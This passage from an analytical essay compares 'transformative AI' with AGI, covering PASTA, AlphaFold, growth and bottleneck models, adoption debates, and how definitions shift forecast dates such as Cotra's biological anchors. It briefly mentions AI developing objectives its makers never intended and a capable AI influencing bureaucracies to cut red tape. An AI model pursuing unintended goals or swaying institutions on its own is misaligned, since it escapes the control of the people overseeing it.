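One could argue that PASTA is AGI under another name because research requires such varied abilities. Researchers read arguments in ordinary language, learn unfamiliar methods, notice when a result looks wrong, persuade funders, repair instruments and decide when to give up. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report, similarly gives learning science from textbooks as effectively as a person can, and then pushing the frontier, as examples of the hardest tasks humans do. A system that could master chemistry from textbooks could presumably master tax law the same way.

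Karnofsky's account of how developers might build PASTA supports this suspicion. In one route he describes, developers first train AIs in generic human abilities, such as brainstorming and learning from books, and then let them study science as a student would. An AI built that way would be close to AGI before it started studying science.

The same summary suggests that companies might one day automate science without one enormous training run, by integrating many systems that are each customised for a different commercial task. Cotra likewise told Filan that several specialised models might together cause a transformative change before anyone could train a single transformative model. This is a good argument against the need for one general system, but a weaker one against the need for an AGI-equivalent system, because dividing the labour doesn't remove any of the tasks. For example, a person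 or a manager AI would still have to notice when a result in chemistry undermines a plan in biology.

PASTA would differ from AGI only in abilities that science does not use, such as much of what is needed to care for people, entertain them and settle their quarrels. Many people do this work, but it may not require reasoning abilities that a good research manager lacks. PASTA in the full sense would therefore probably have most of AGI's cognitive range and lack only skills it had not been trained in.

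AI that automates only one science could be much narrower, and Karnofsky meant his 2016 definition to allow for it. But the fewer fields a system covers, the less plausible it is that its discoveries would transform everything else. To be transformative, a machine that did only materials science would need to discover something as important as the steam engine.

### Protein structures as a test case

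AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best real example of narrow ability at the frontier of science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to find shapes one at a time by experiment, often with X-rays, and a single protein could take months or years. AlphaFold learned from published structures to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, but it cannot read a paper or plan an experiment. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

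This is solid evidence that AI without general ability can do part of science far better and faster than any person. But that part was unusually suitable for AI. It had an exact question, decades of recorded answers to learn from, and a regular contest that tested predictions against unpublished protein shapes. Choosing which protein to target in Alzheimer's disease has none of these advantages. Researchers have argued for decades about whether the protein deposits in patients' brains cause the disease or merely accompany it, and answering that takes judgement about a large and contradictory body of evidence.

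Drug discovery shows how much an advance at one step can help the whole process. A drug maker usually chooses a protein to act on, finds a molecule that fits it, and tests the molecule in cells and animals, then in people. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that no laboratory had solved, and a 2024 version also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including small ones of the kind used in drugs. Many projects can therefore start sooner and with a better idea of where a drug might bind. But about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they harm patients or don't help them enough, and both problems are hard to predict from a protein's shape.

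By 2026 AlphaFold had changed the beginning of drug discovery much more than the end, partly because a new medicine commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients. DeepMind released its first large collection of predictions in 2021, so a project that began with one of them would normally still be in development. The number of approved medicines is therefore a poor guide to AlphaFold's eventual value. But the delay itself matters, because medicine did not speed up nearly as much as the study of protein shapes.

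AlphaFold does only one step of drug discovery, so its success doesn't show whether AI could do all of it without general ability. The other steps require varied reading, judgement and contact with patients. The laboratory machine would have to do all of these steps, and would therefore be a much more general system than AlphaFold even if it worked only in medicine.

### The work left to people

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls this the weakest point of his argument and asks what would happen if AI automated only 99% of the work that scientific progress requires. AI might propose experiments that it could not run, or run them and then have to wait for regulators. People might not trust it with tasks it could do. The remaining 1% could then limit how fast science advances. Some delays would remain even under full automation. For example, a five-year trial of a drug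 to prevent strokes takes five years no matter who runs it.

Karnofsky accepted that his conclusions depend on extreme automation, but replied that this automation need not cover the whole economy. If AI kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and probes that build more computers in space, each improvement could supply energy, materials or computing power for the next. People could keep doing everything else. He acknowledged that he had not shown in detail how AI would automate the activities on his list.

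The list covers a small part of the economy but a wide range of abilities. Turning ore into a working solar panel involves mining, chemistry, transport, quality control and many repairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate an extreme version of the same problem, which is when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never come. Their disagreement is partly about robots and tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but don't write down.

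A revolution could happen long before AI reached that point. People would still be around to repair the robots, and firms that needed them would pay them well. The loop would slow down only if too few people could do the work or if training them took too long.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much physical work would hold back an economy in which AI did all the remote work. It used a language model to label the tasks in an American database of occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. The answer depends on how easily remote work can replace other work, which economists express as the *elasticity of substitution*. Firms mostly need both kinds of work when the elasticity is below 1, but can do more of one and less of the other when it is well above 1.

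Epoch AI compared two values for the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work: a pessimistic 0.5, which economists use for food and other goods, and an optimistic 10. In both cases it assumed that digital workers would multiply the supply of remote labour by 100 to 1,000 and that half the displaced workers would move into other work. American output would double with the low value and rise more than tenfold with the high one, which Epoch AI thought more realistic. Over a decade, that would mean growth of about 7% a year with the low value and at least 26% with the high one.

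Cotra claims that the virtual professional is sufficient, but her test requires growth of about 32% a year, and the cautious case falls far short of that. However, the calculation leaves out any speed-up in research, and virtual professionals would presumably include scientists and engineers. Her claim is therefore safest if research drives growth, and doubtful if growth comes only from replacing office workers.

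Epoch AI's main evidence for easy replacement comes from the pandemic. In early 2020 roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Another possible explanation, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that many office jobs could always have been done at home. Nurses, farmers and delivery drivers also kept working in person, so the pandemic did not test whether remote work could replace theirs. Studies of how easily college-educated workers replace others provide better, though still indirect, evidence. Most of their estimates of the elasticity of substitution fall between 1 and 3.

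The same analysis bears on whether the virtual professional, Cotra's example of a transformative system, would meet the labour condition of Karnofsky's Definition #2. It cites an earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, who found that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home and that these jobs paid about 46% of wages. Both shares are below half, so if the world's figures are similar or lower, the virtual professional could fail the labour condition, although it might meet the science condition.

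Software research looks like the activity least exposed to physical limits, since testing a program doesn't require extracting raw materials. But the work cannot always be done in parallel. Having a million virtual researchers helps little if each experiment depends on the result of the one before. According to a July 2026 report included in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, a guide to the group's forecasting research, limits on parallel research could delay a technological singularity, meaning runaway progress, even after AI has automated research and development.

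So the work left to people is a serious obstacle to explosive growth within a few years, but a smaller one to a change as slow as the industrial revolution.

### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

The three premises concern AI that makes people richer or speeds up invention. AI could also bring on a transition by changing who holds power, which requires much less economic breadth. Karnofsky thought AI might reduce the labour needed for surveillance. That need for labour limited the secret police of the twentieth century, who could open letters and tap telephones but never had enough people reading and listening to follow everyone.

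Narrow software would not solve this completely. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 100 million people are organising against the government, and its software correctly classifies 99% of the organisers and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 organisers and about a million other people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an organiser. To pick out the organisers, the police would need software that can follow a conversation, recognise jokes and code words, and judge what somebody intends. That takes a broad command of language, but no ability to do science or run a company. A government might not even need such accurate software, because people who fear being flagged may never start to organise.

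Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police officers to enforce their orders, and these people could refuse, as some Soviet units did during the failed coup of August 1991. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, could remove that check. They would need to recognise people, move through streets and work together, but they could do all this without being able to do office work.

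Human workers aren't a bottleneck in this scenario because nothing has to speed up. People could go on growing food, teaching and maintaining the drones at the usual pace while the government became impossible to remove. The scenario is doubtful mainly because the government might not stay in power for good. Rival countries might overtake it, its own officials might use the system against one another, and it would need a continuing supply of chips.

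Weapons could also cause a transition in relations between countries, although the example of nuclear weapons is a reason not to assume they would. Dewey pointed out that governments might react to transformative AI before it existed, through arms races or a preemptive attack. The change could then begin while AI systems were still quite limited.

### What "AGI" would leave out

Fully automating research seems to need so much breadth that some readers may question whether the term "transformative AI" is still useful. Cotra told Filan it was only "slightly broader" than AGI, and it captured what she thought was strategically important about AGI. If every plausible revolution required a system equivalent to AGI, one term might be enough, and AGI has the advantage that evaluators can at least try to test for it.

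Replacing "transformative AI" with "AGI" would exclude some important cases, most clearly the surveillance state. The software involved could fail most of a standard test of general ability, so a government that waited for AGI before discussing permanent dictatorship could wait too long. The replacement would also exclude collections of systems. If a dozen companies each automated a different part of research, each product could fail a test for AGI even if together they did the work of PASTA.

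Narrower systems can also carry different risks. Drexler's services would offer many of the benefits of advanced AI without any single program having broad goals. Karnofsky, however, warned that PASTA might develop objectives its makers never intended, and that it could be dangerous even if it outperformed people in only some domains. An AI that was very good at designing pathogens and bad at everything else would need strict control, though it would not be AGI.

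Dewey compared AI to the fuels of the industrial revolution, which came to supply most of the energy people used, and imagined a time when most of humanity's influence on the world would pass through AI systems. Whether AI is transformative in this sense depends on how much people rely on it, and they could rely heavily on systems with large gaps in their abilities, which the broader term "transformative AI" can include.

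Some writers use "transformative AI" and "AGI" interchangeably without comment. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, describes her headline forecast as "an AGI timeline". Cotra had forecast the arrival of a transformative model, which she thought could be somewhat less capable than a human overall. Someone who judged her forecast by when AGI appeared would be waiting for a more capable system than she described.

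## General AI without a transformation

People who use "AGI" and "transformative AI" as synonyms assume that AI with the full range of human abilities would be enough to cause a second industrial revolution. Standard growth models give this assumption considerable support, provided that machines can do both physical and office work. Most doubts concern factors outside the AI, such as the power supply, the law and how quickly firms change the way they operate.

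### Workers that an economy can build

Unlike a firm, which can spend its profits on more machines, a country cannot use its output to add workers within a generation. Davidson argued in his 2021 report that before about 1900, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up until richer families began to have fewer children. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he thought AI could start a similar loop, in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

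Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put this loop into a small model. Output is

Y = AK^β

where A is the level of technology, K is everything the economy can make more of, and β measures how strongly output responds to K. Today K consists of machines and buildings. Once AI can do human work, K includes the workforce too, and the loop runs as follows:

1. The economy saves part of its output.
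2. Some of the savings buy more machines and AI workers, which raises K.
3. The rest pays for research, which raises A.
4. Output rises, so the next round of savings is larger.

Ideas get harder to find, so research brings diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25% (a factor of 2^0.32). If copying every worker and machine doubles output (β = 1), then doubling both K and research multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Because output grows by more than the inputs, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If β = 0.68, output exactly doubles and growth is steady. If β is lower, growth slows down. In their figures, the exponent for machines alone is about 0.3, which helps explain why two centuries of investment in machinery have not made growth accelerate in this way.

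Nobody can copy land, and a shortage of it would push β below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu think the threshold of 0.68 is low enough that β could still exceed it. They estimate that the world could build on about a hundred times as much land as it does now. If land use had to grow in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would use up that land in less than 18 years. The shortage would then end explosive growth, but output would already have grown about a hundredfold and transformed the world.

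In another of their models, growth takes off even without new inventions, because AI workers are cheap. It passes 30% a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI worker as productive as the average American, and s is the share of output that the economy saves. They put c at $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. The economy then has to save 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Chip prices that halve every two and a half years would close this gap in about eight years.

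These costs leave out robots. If every AI worker also needed a $100,000 body, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, the required saving rate would be about 83%. Mass production would presumably make robots cheaper, but nobody knows by how much. The model is therefore better evidence about an economy of office work than about one that also includes construction and farming.

Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of nine objections to explosive growth "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it. They still gave only about even odds of explosive growth this century if AGI arrived, partly because several modest doubts add up and partly because the models describe an economy unlike any that economists have observed. They report that Davidson put the chance at 30%.

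### Steps that wait for one another

The case against a rapid transformation begins with the time it takes to complete steps in sequence. Suppose a new railway line takes eight years of surveys, design, contracts and legal argument, then two years of construction. If AI did the first eight years' work instantly, the project would take two years instead of ten, a fivefold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up would mean finishing in one year, so AI would have to make 90% of the work instant. In general, if a share p of the work becomes instant, the speed-up is 1/(1 − p). Better AI cannot raise this figure unless it takes over more of the steps.

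Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). They imagine an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. Opinion pieces can't replace buildings, so writing a hundred times faster might only double the size of the economy. The railway formula gives almost the same answer if writing is half the work, since 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) is about 1.98.

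The economist William Baumol noted in the 1960s that the least improved sector can hold back the rest. As factories and farms became more productive, televisions and food got cheaper, while health care and education took up a growing share of income. Ramani and Wang expect some sectors to lag in a similar way as AI advances. Machines have lagged at manual dexterity, and experts know much that they have never written down. Some obstacles are political. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades.

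Slow steps also limit research. If AI summarises scientific papers but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes, the pipetting limits how quickly they can produce the next paper. Ramani and Wang conclude that, to be transformative, AI must overcome all the essential obstacles, and that overcoming only most of them may achieve little.

Some of their evidence now looks weaker. They took OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a possible sign that scaling up models was losing its appeal, but OpenAI released GPT-5 two years later. Their argument about slow steps does not depend on this evidence, since it applies to any AI, however capable, that cannot speed up the rest of the process.

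A more serious weakness is that an economy is more flexible than a railway project. People who cannot afford a new house can extend an old one, and workers who lose automated jobs can move into those that remain. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for both responses. If f is the share of work that AI cannot do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

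When σ is zero, no task can stand in for another, and the formula gives the same result as the railway.

| Share of work AI takes over | Rise in output, no substitution (σ = 0) | Rise in output, σ = 1/3 | Rise in output, σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 11-fold | 25-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

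Most estimates of how easily American firms substitute machines for workers fall between 0.45 and 0.87, so Erdil and Besiroglu consider 1/3 pessimistic. But those estimates come from an economy in which people still do much of the work, and substituting one task for another may be harder than substituting machines for workers.

The industrial revolution raised living standards in advanced economies about twentyfold. To match that, AI would have to automate 95% of the work with no substitution, 86% if σ is 1/3, and 78% if σ is 1/2. These are one-off gains, and whether they count as explosive growth depends on how quickly they arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu round the eightfold case to roughly tenfold and say it is enough for explosive growth if it takes less than a decade. This is slightly generous, since an eightfold rise over ten years averages 23% a year and would have to happen in under eight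 years to average 30%.

The formula also assumes that AI can supply its share of the work in unlimited amounts, and that everyone who loses a job can do one of the remaining jobs. If nobody could change jobs, the eightfold rise would shrink to twofold. Licensing rules and long training requirements could therefore limit growth as much as any weakness in the AI.

### Recent models of the last bottleneck

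*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives the economist Pascual Restrepo's more exact definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires people or machines to do ever more of it, or if an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Growing food would qualify if each additional meal became ever more valuable as everything else became abundant. Entertainment might not be a bottleneck, because an economy could perhaps grow forever without more of it.

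Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every bottleneck task. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises his result, growth then comes from the expansion of computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace each person's skills. The Moravec paper assumes instead that some essential tasks are physical and hard to automate. If computing power stops growing at some finite level, people can keep those jobs merely because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep them only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, which is a strong assumption because human bodies already do all these tasks.

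*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also reports a 2026 result by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who found that automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in production. The paper proposes verification, the human work of checking what AI produces, as the ultimate weak link. It argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must check prevents runaway growth.

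That may be right about growth that accelerates forever, but a revolution need not last forever. According to the table, automating 99% of the work raises output a hundredfold even without substitution, which is five times the twentyfold rise that followed the industrial revolution in advanced economies. But this would require nearly everyone to become a checker. If checking needed rare expertise and the number of checkers could only triple, output without substitution would also only triple.

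Whether the remaining 1% is minor or crippling thus depends on the people available to do it, and most growth models describe those people very simply. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that includes several bottlenecks, uses one constant number for how well AI and human work substitute for each other. It omits regulations that could reserve some of the work of lawyers or judges for people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* surveys research up to 2026 and calls the predicted paths of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive".

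### Invention, products and adoption

Growth models of full automation usually start when AI can do the work and firms are already using it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, focus on the period before that. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word is not meant to be dismissive. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, which each proceed at their own pace.

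In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides adoption into two stages and gives each its own measure and limits.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | AI can often do a task but not reliably |
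| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes may be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

On this account, AGI in a laboratory completes only the invention stage. Factories, for instance, had to reorganise before electricity made them much more productive. Narayanan's present-day example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, but forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he does not attribute the expected growth to any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI.

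The stages also depend on one another, because some lessons come only from use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better than any human at chess after three hours playing against itself. Waymo's cars had to learn from careful trials on real roads, and when the article appeared, after some twenty years of development, they still could not offer rides on freeways or in snow. A system that learned everything it needed from simulation could skip such trials, but managing a hospital or a school is more like driving than like playing chess.

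In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes that adoption must be slow. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but doctors have started to consult ChatGPT without waiting for permission. A general AI system can fit into existing work much as a new assistant would, and needs less reorganisation than a dedicated machine. The group also rejects the idea that learning from experience has a fixed speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in months, so it sees no reason why future AI should need decades.

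The reply is persuasive about how quickly individuals start using AI but weaker on institutions. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still sees patients one at a time in the same hospital. It also matters that a teenager learns to drive after more than fifteen years of experience with the physical world.

Two other replies question the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual impact does not make AI similar to past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the essay as allowing that systems close to AGI could replace people in much of their work over a few decades, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for such a change.

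Karnofsky's Definition #1 has no deadline, so a change that took fifty years could satisfy it if it was large enough. Narayanan predicts that most work will become specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and he compares this change to the industrial revolution. His forecast may therefore include transformative AI in the strong sense, though it would not meet a definition that requires very fast growth. Ramani and Wang look for growth per head above 3% a year, the long-run ceiling in the most advanced economy, and suggest that AI may instead end up like the steam engine. But Karnofsky would count AI as transformative if it did as much over the next two centuries as steam power helped to do over the last two.

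### Whether faster AI research removes the obstacles

Ramani and Wang most often hear the reply that AI will soon automate AI research, and that the resulting intelligence will solve the remaining problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop like the one Karnofsky expected from PASTA, in which automated AI researchers build better ones. The AI Futures Project adds that AI laboratories face few of the usual barriers to adoption, because they are lightly regulated and know how to use their own products.

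Here too, some inputs grow more slowly than others. AI research needs computing power for experiments and data for training. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop sustains itself only if each advance makes the next one sufficiently easier. This effect can weaken if AI labour multiplies while computing power for experiments or human research judgement does not. If these inputs are strong complements, more AI researchers eventually add little.

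*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models that treat researchers as interchangeable. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT model. The paper separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. In the railway example, greater efficiency speeds up the eight years of office work, while greater capability lets AI start on the construction. AI that gains only efficiency eventually reaches the limit of 1/(1 − p).

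Ramani and Wang think that automating AI research runs into many of the same obstacles as automating the economy. They suggest that building an AI able to solve every other problem might first require solving those problems. That argument goes too far if software research needs few physical steps, and they name Davidson's work as probably the best case against their view. But even if AI could speed up its own development, the first result would be a very capable AI in a laboratory. The AI Futures Project expects such a system to help overcome outside barriers, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor expect innovation and adoption to keep to a human pace even if AI methods advance faster. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and that it might cause some sudden effects even if wider adoption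 stayed slow.

### The same system in two worlds

All these arguments concern AI that can do nearly everything a person can. Suppose two countries get identical copies of such a system. One lets it do 95% of the work, and the other reserves 40% of the work for people by law. If tasks can't substitute for one another, output rises 20-fold in the first country and 2.5-fold in the second. The first increase is about as large as the rise in living standards after the industrial revolution. An effect-based definition could class the system as transformative only in the first country, even though both countries have the same software.

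Shortages of computing hardware and energy could also keep general AI from being transformative. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human workers at most, fewer than the American labour force of 165 million. AGI software released that year would have had large effects on a few industries, but a second industrial revolution would have required factories to make more chips and power stations to supply the electricity to run them.

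Adoption also varies between places and industries. In an interview with the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, Korinek worries that Europe uses AI less than the United States, and that heavy regulation could cut it off from the most advanced systems. He expects health care and education to adopt AI more slowly than finance or technology. He also thinks that societies may reserve some care work, artistic performance and positions of moral authority for people even when machines could fill these roles. Such a society would choose to automate fewer jobs, and would grow more slowly than AI would allow.

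Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. They regard whether a system meets this definition as a fact about the world, and call it a "category error" to test for it in a laboratory. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people.

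The definition's dependence on a system's surroundings is a defect for a regulator, because a developer who applies for a licence cannot be responsible for how quickly every hospital will reorganise. If a law covered only transformative AI and its restrictions kept a system from changing society, the system would no longer meet the definition that justified restricting it.

This dependence is useful to a government that wants to know how its own country will change. A measure of ability alone would be the same in both countries above, though one needs to prepare for mass unemployment or a great increase in wealth and the other has more time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that effects on society usually come from the interaction between a technology and the people who use it, rather than from the technology alone. If so, a government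 can alter many of the conditions that make AI transformative, such as the rules for opening power stations or the training available to displaced workers.

The importance of surrounding conditions also depends on the kind of transformation. Growth on the scale of the industrial revolution needs millions of firms to change, and any of the obstacles above could delay it. But an army can adopt autonomous weapons on the orders of a few people, and a small group could use AI to design a pathogen even if the rest of the economy did not use AI. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is weak evidence that these military and pathogen risks will develop slowly.

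## How the definition changes the forecast date

Published median dates for advanced AI range from 2028 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but many also predicted different events, sometimes under the same name. A reader who compares only the years can mistake a difference in definition for a difference of opinion.

### Three dates for one technology

A forecast can refer to the year when a system could do something, the year when it is in wide use, or the year when its effects arrive. Suppose three forecasters agree that a company could build an AI capable of all office work in 2032, that most firms will use it by 2042, and that by 2050 it will have changed the economy as deeply as factories did. If each gives a different one of these years as the date for "transformative AI", they will seem to disagree by up to 18 years, although they expect the same events.

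Even "could" has several meanings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, so a task can be feasible before anyone builds the system. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy used a still earlier point, the year when a developer could afford the necessary computing power.

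The wait between ability and use may be long. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He suggests ten years as a naive median for AI, because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. AI could shorten the wait further by helping to organise its own adoption. On his median, someone who defines transformative AI by its use should forecast a date about ten years later than someone who defines it by ability, even if they agree about everything else.

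By Stein-Perlman's criteria for a forecasting target, a revolution-scale transition is important enough, but it is hard to forecast and depends on more than the AI's properties. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is more definite, but Stein-Perlman expects it to come after the events that deserve attention. Forecasters should also state their conditions, such as whether the date assumes that no catastrophe comes first and that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

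### Ten per cent by 2036

Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a year he used only because it was 20 years after his post. He called the estimate moderately robust, but he was highly confident only that a very thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

The survey Karnofsky found most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, asked leading researchers when they expected a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), using an older and less demanding definition of the term. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky thought that nearly any system meeting that definition would also be transformative by his own. Transformative AI should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, so the survey could support a forecast of transformative AI.

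He still gave the survey little weight. He suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, that enthusiasts were more likely to take part, and that researchers were extrapolating from past progress without accounting for the money and people then entering the field. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which technical problems remained.

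### Computing power in place of impact

Cotra's 2020 report tried to put that estimate on a firmer basis. Nobody can extrapolate a trend towards "a second industrial revolution", so she used something measurable, the amount of computing needed to train a transformative model (the single widely copied system described earlier). In her method, known as biological anchors, she first estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020, using the human brain as a guide, and then estimated when an AI project could afford it.

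For most of her anchors, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a formula that can be simplified to

training computation = F × H × N

F is the amount of computation the model does per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. Cotra put it at about 10^16 FLOP (floating-point arithmetic operations), ten times her estimate for the brain. H is the *effective horizon*, roughly how much experience the model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. N is the number of these stretches that training requires, and it rises with the size of the model.

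If a model needs 10^14 stretches of about nine subjective hours (3 × 10^4 seconds) each, training takes 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which matches her middle estimate. Stretches of a few seconds would make the total thousands of times smaller, and stretches of a year would make it about a thousand times larger.

Epoch AI published a guide to the report that gives the anchors and the weight Cotra placed on each.

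| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
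| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

To estimate when training a transformative model would become affordable, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. This gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid false precision. Karnofsky's summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, gives about 50%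 by 2055, so three different medians are in circulation for the same report.

This calculation barely depends on AI's effect on the world. Epoch AI suspected that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI, since the estimate depends mostly on the comparison with the brain. Her 2052 date is therefore close to a forecast of when people could afford to train something like a human mind. Transformative AI could come sooner if several specialised models were enough. Cotra told Filan that it could also come later if developers had the computing power but lacked the right data or training environments.

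The definition affects the training horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that models trained with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service calls and routine coding, which might be transformative in the shallow sense. A revolution might also require models that learn difficult new skills efficiently. Natural selection may have shaped that ability over generations lasting years, so training for it could need a long horizon. By her median estimates, a long-horizon model takes 100,000 times as much computing as a short-horizon one.

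### Why the date moved

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She listed her reasons in rough order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had pictured something close to the virtual professional, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since that would soon lead to the rest. This reduced her estimates of both the model's size and the horizon.

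So part of the ten-year shift came from forecasting an earlier event on the way to the same revolution. Her other reasons concerned the technology, and she did not say how much of the shift came from those and how much from the change of event.

The error that her critics and admirers now discuss most is unrelated to the definition. In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten judged that her original median no longer seemed plausible, mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than she expected. She and Tom Davidson, who built a successor to her model, had expected effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's later data showed 10.7-fold annual growth.

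A simple calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 21 years, by 2041, while 10.7-fold growth would close it in about 11, by 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected spending and price improvements to eventually level off. Davidson's 2023 model gave 2043, and John Crox's 2025 rerun with Epoch AI's figures gave 2030.

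### One group of researchers, two questions

The closest anyone has come to an experiment on wording is a survey AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which refers to every task, and others about the "full automation of labor", which refers to every occupation. The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI (1,714 answers) and 2116 for full automation (774 answers).

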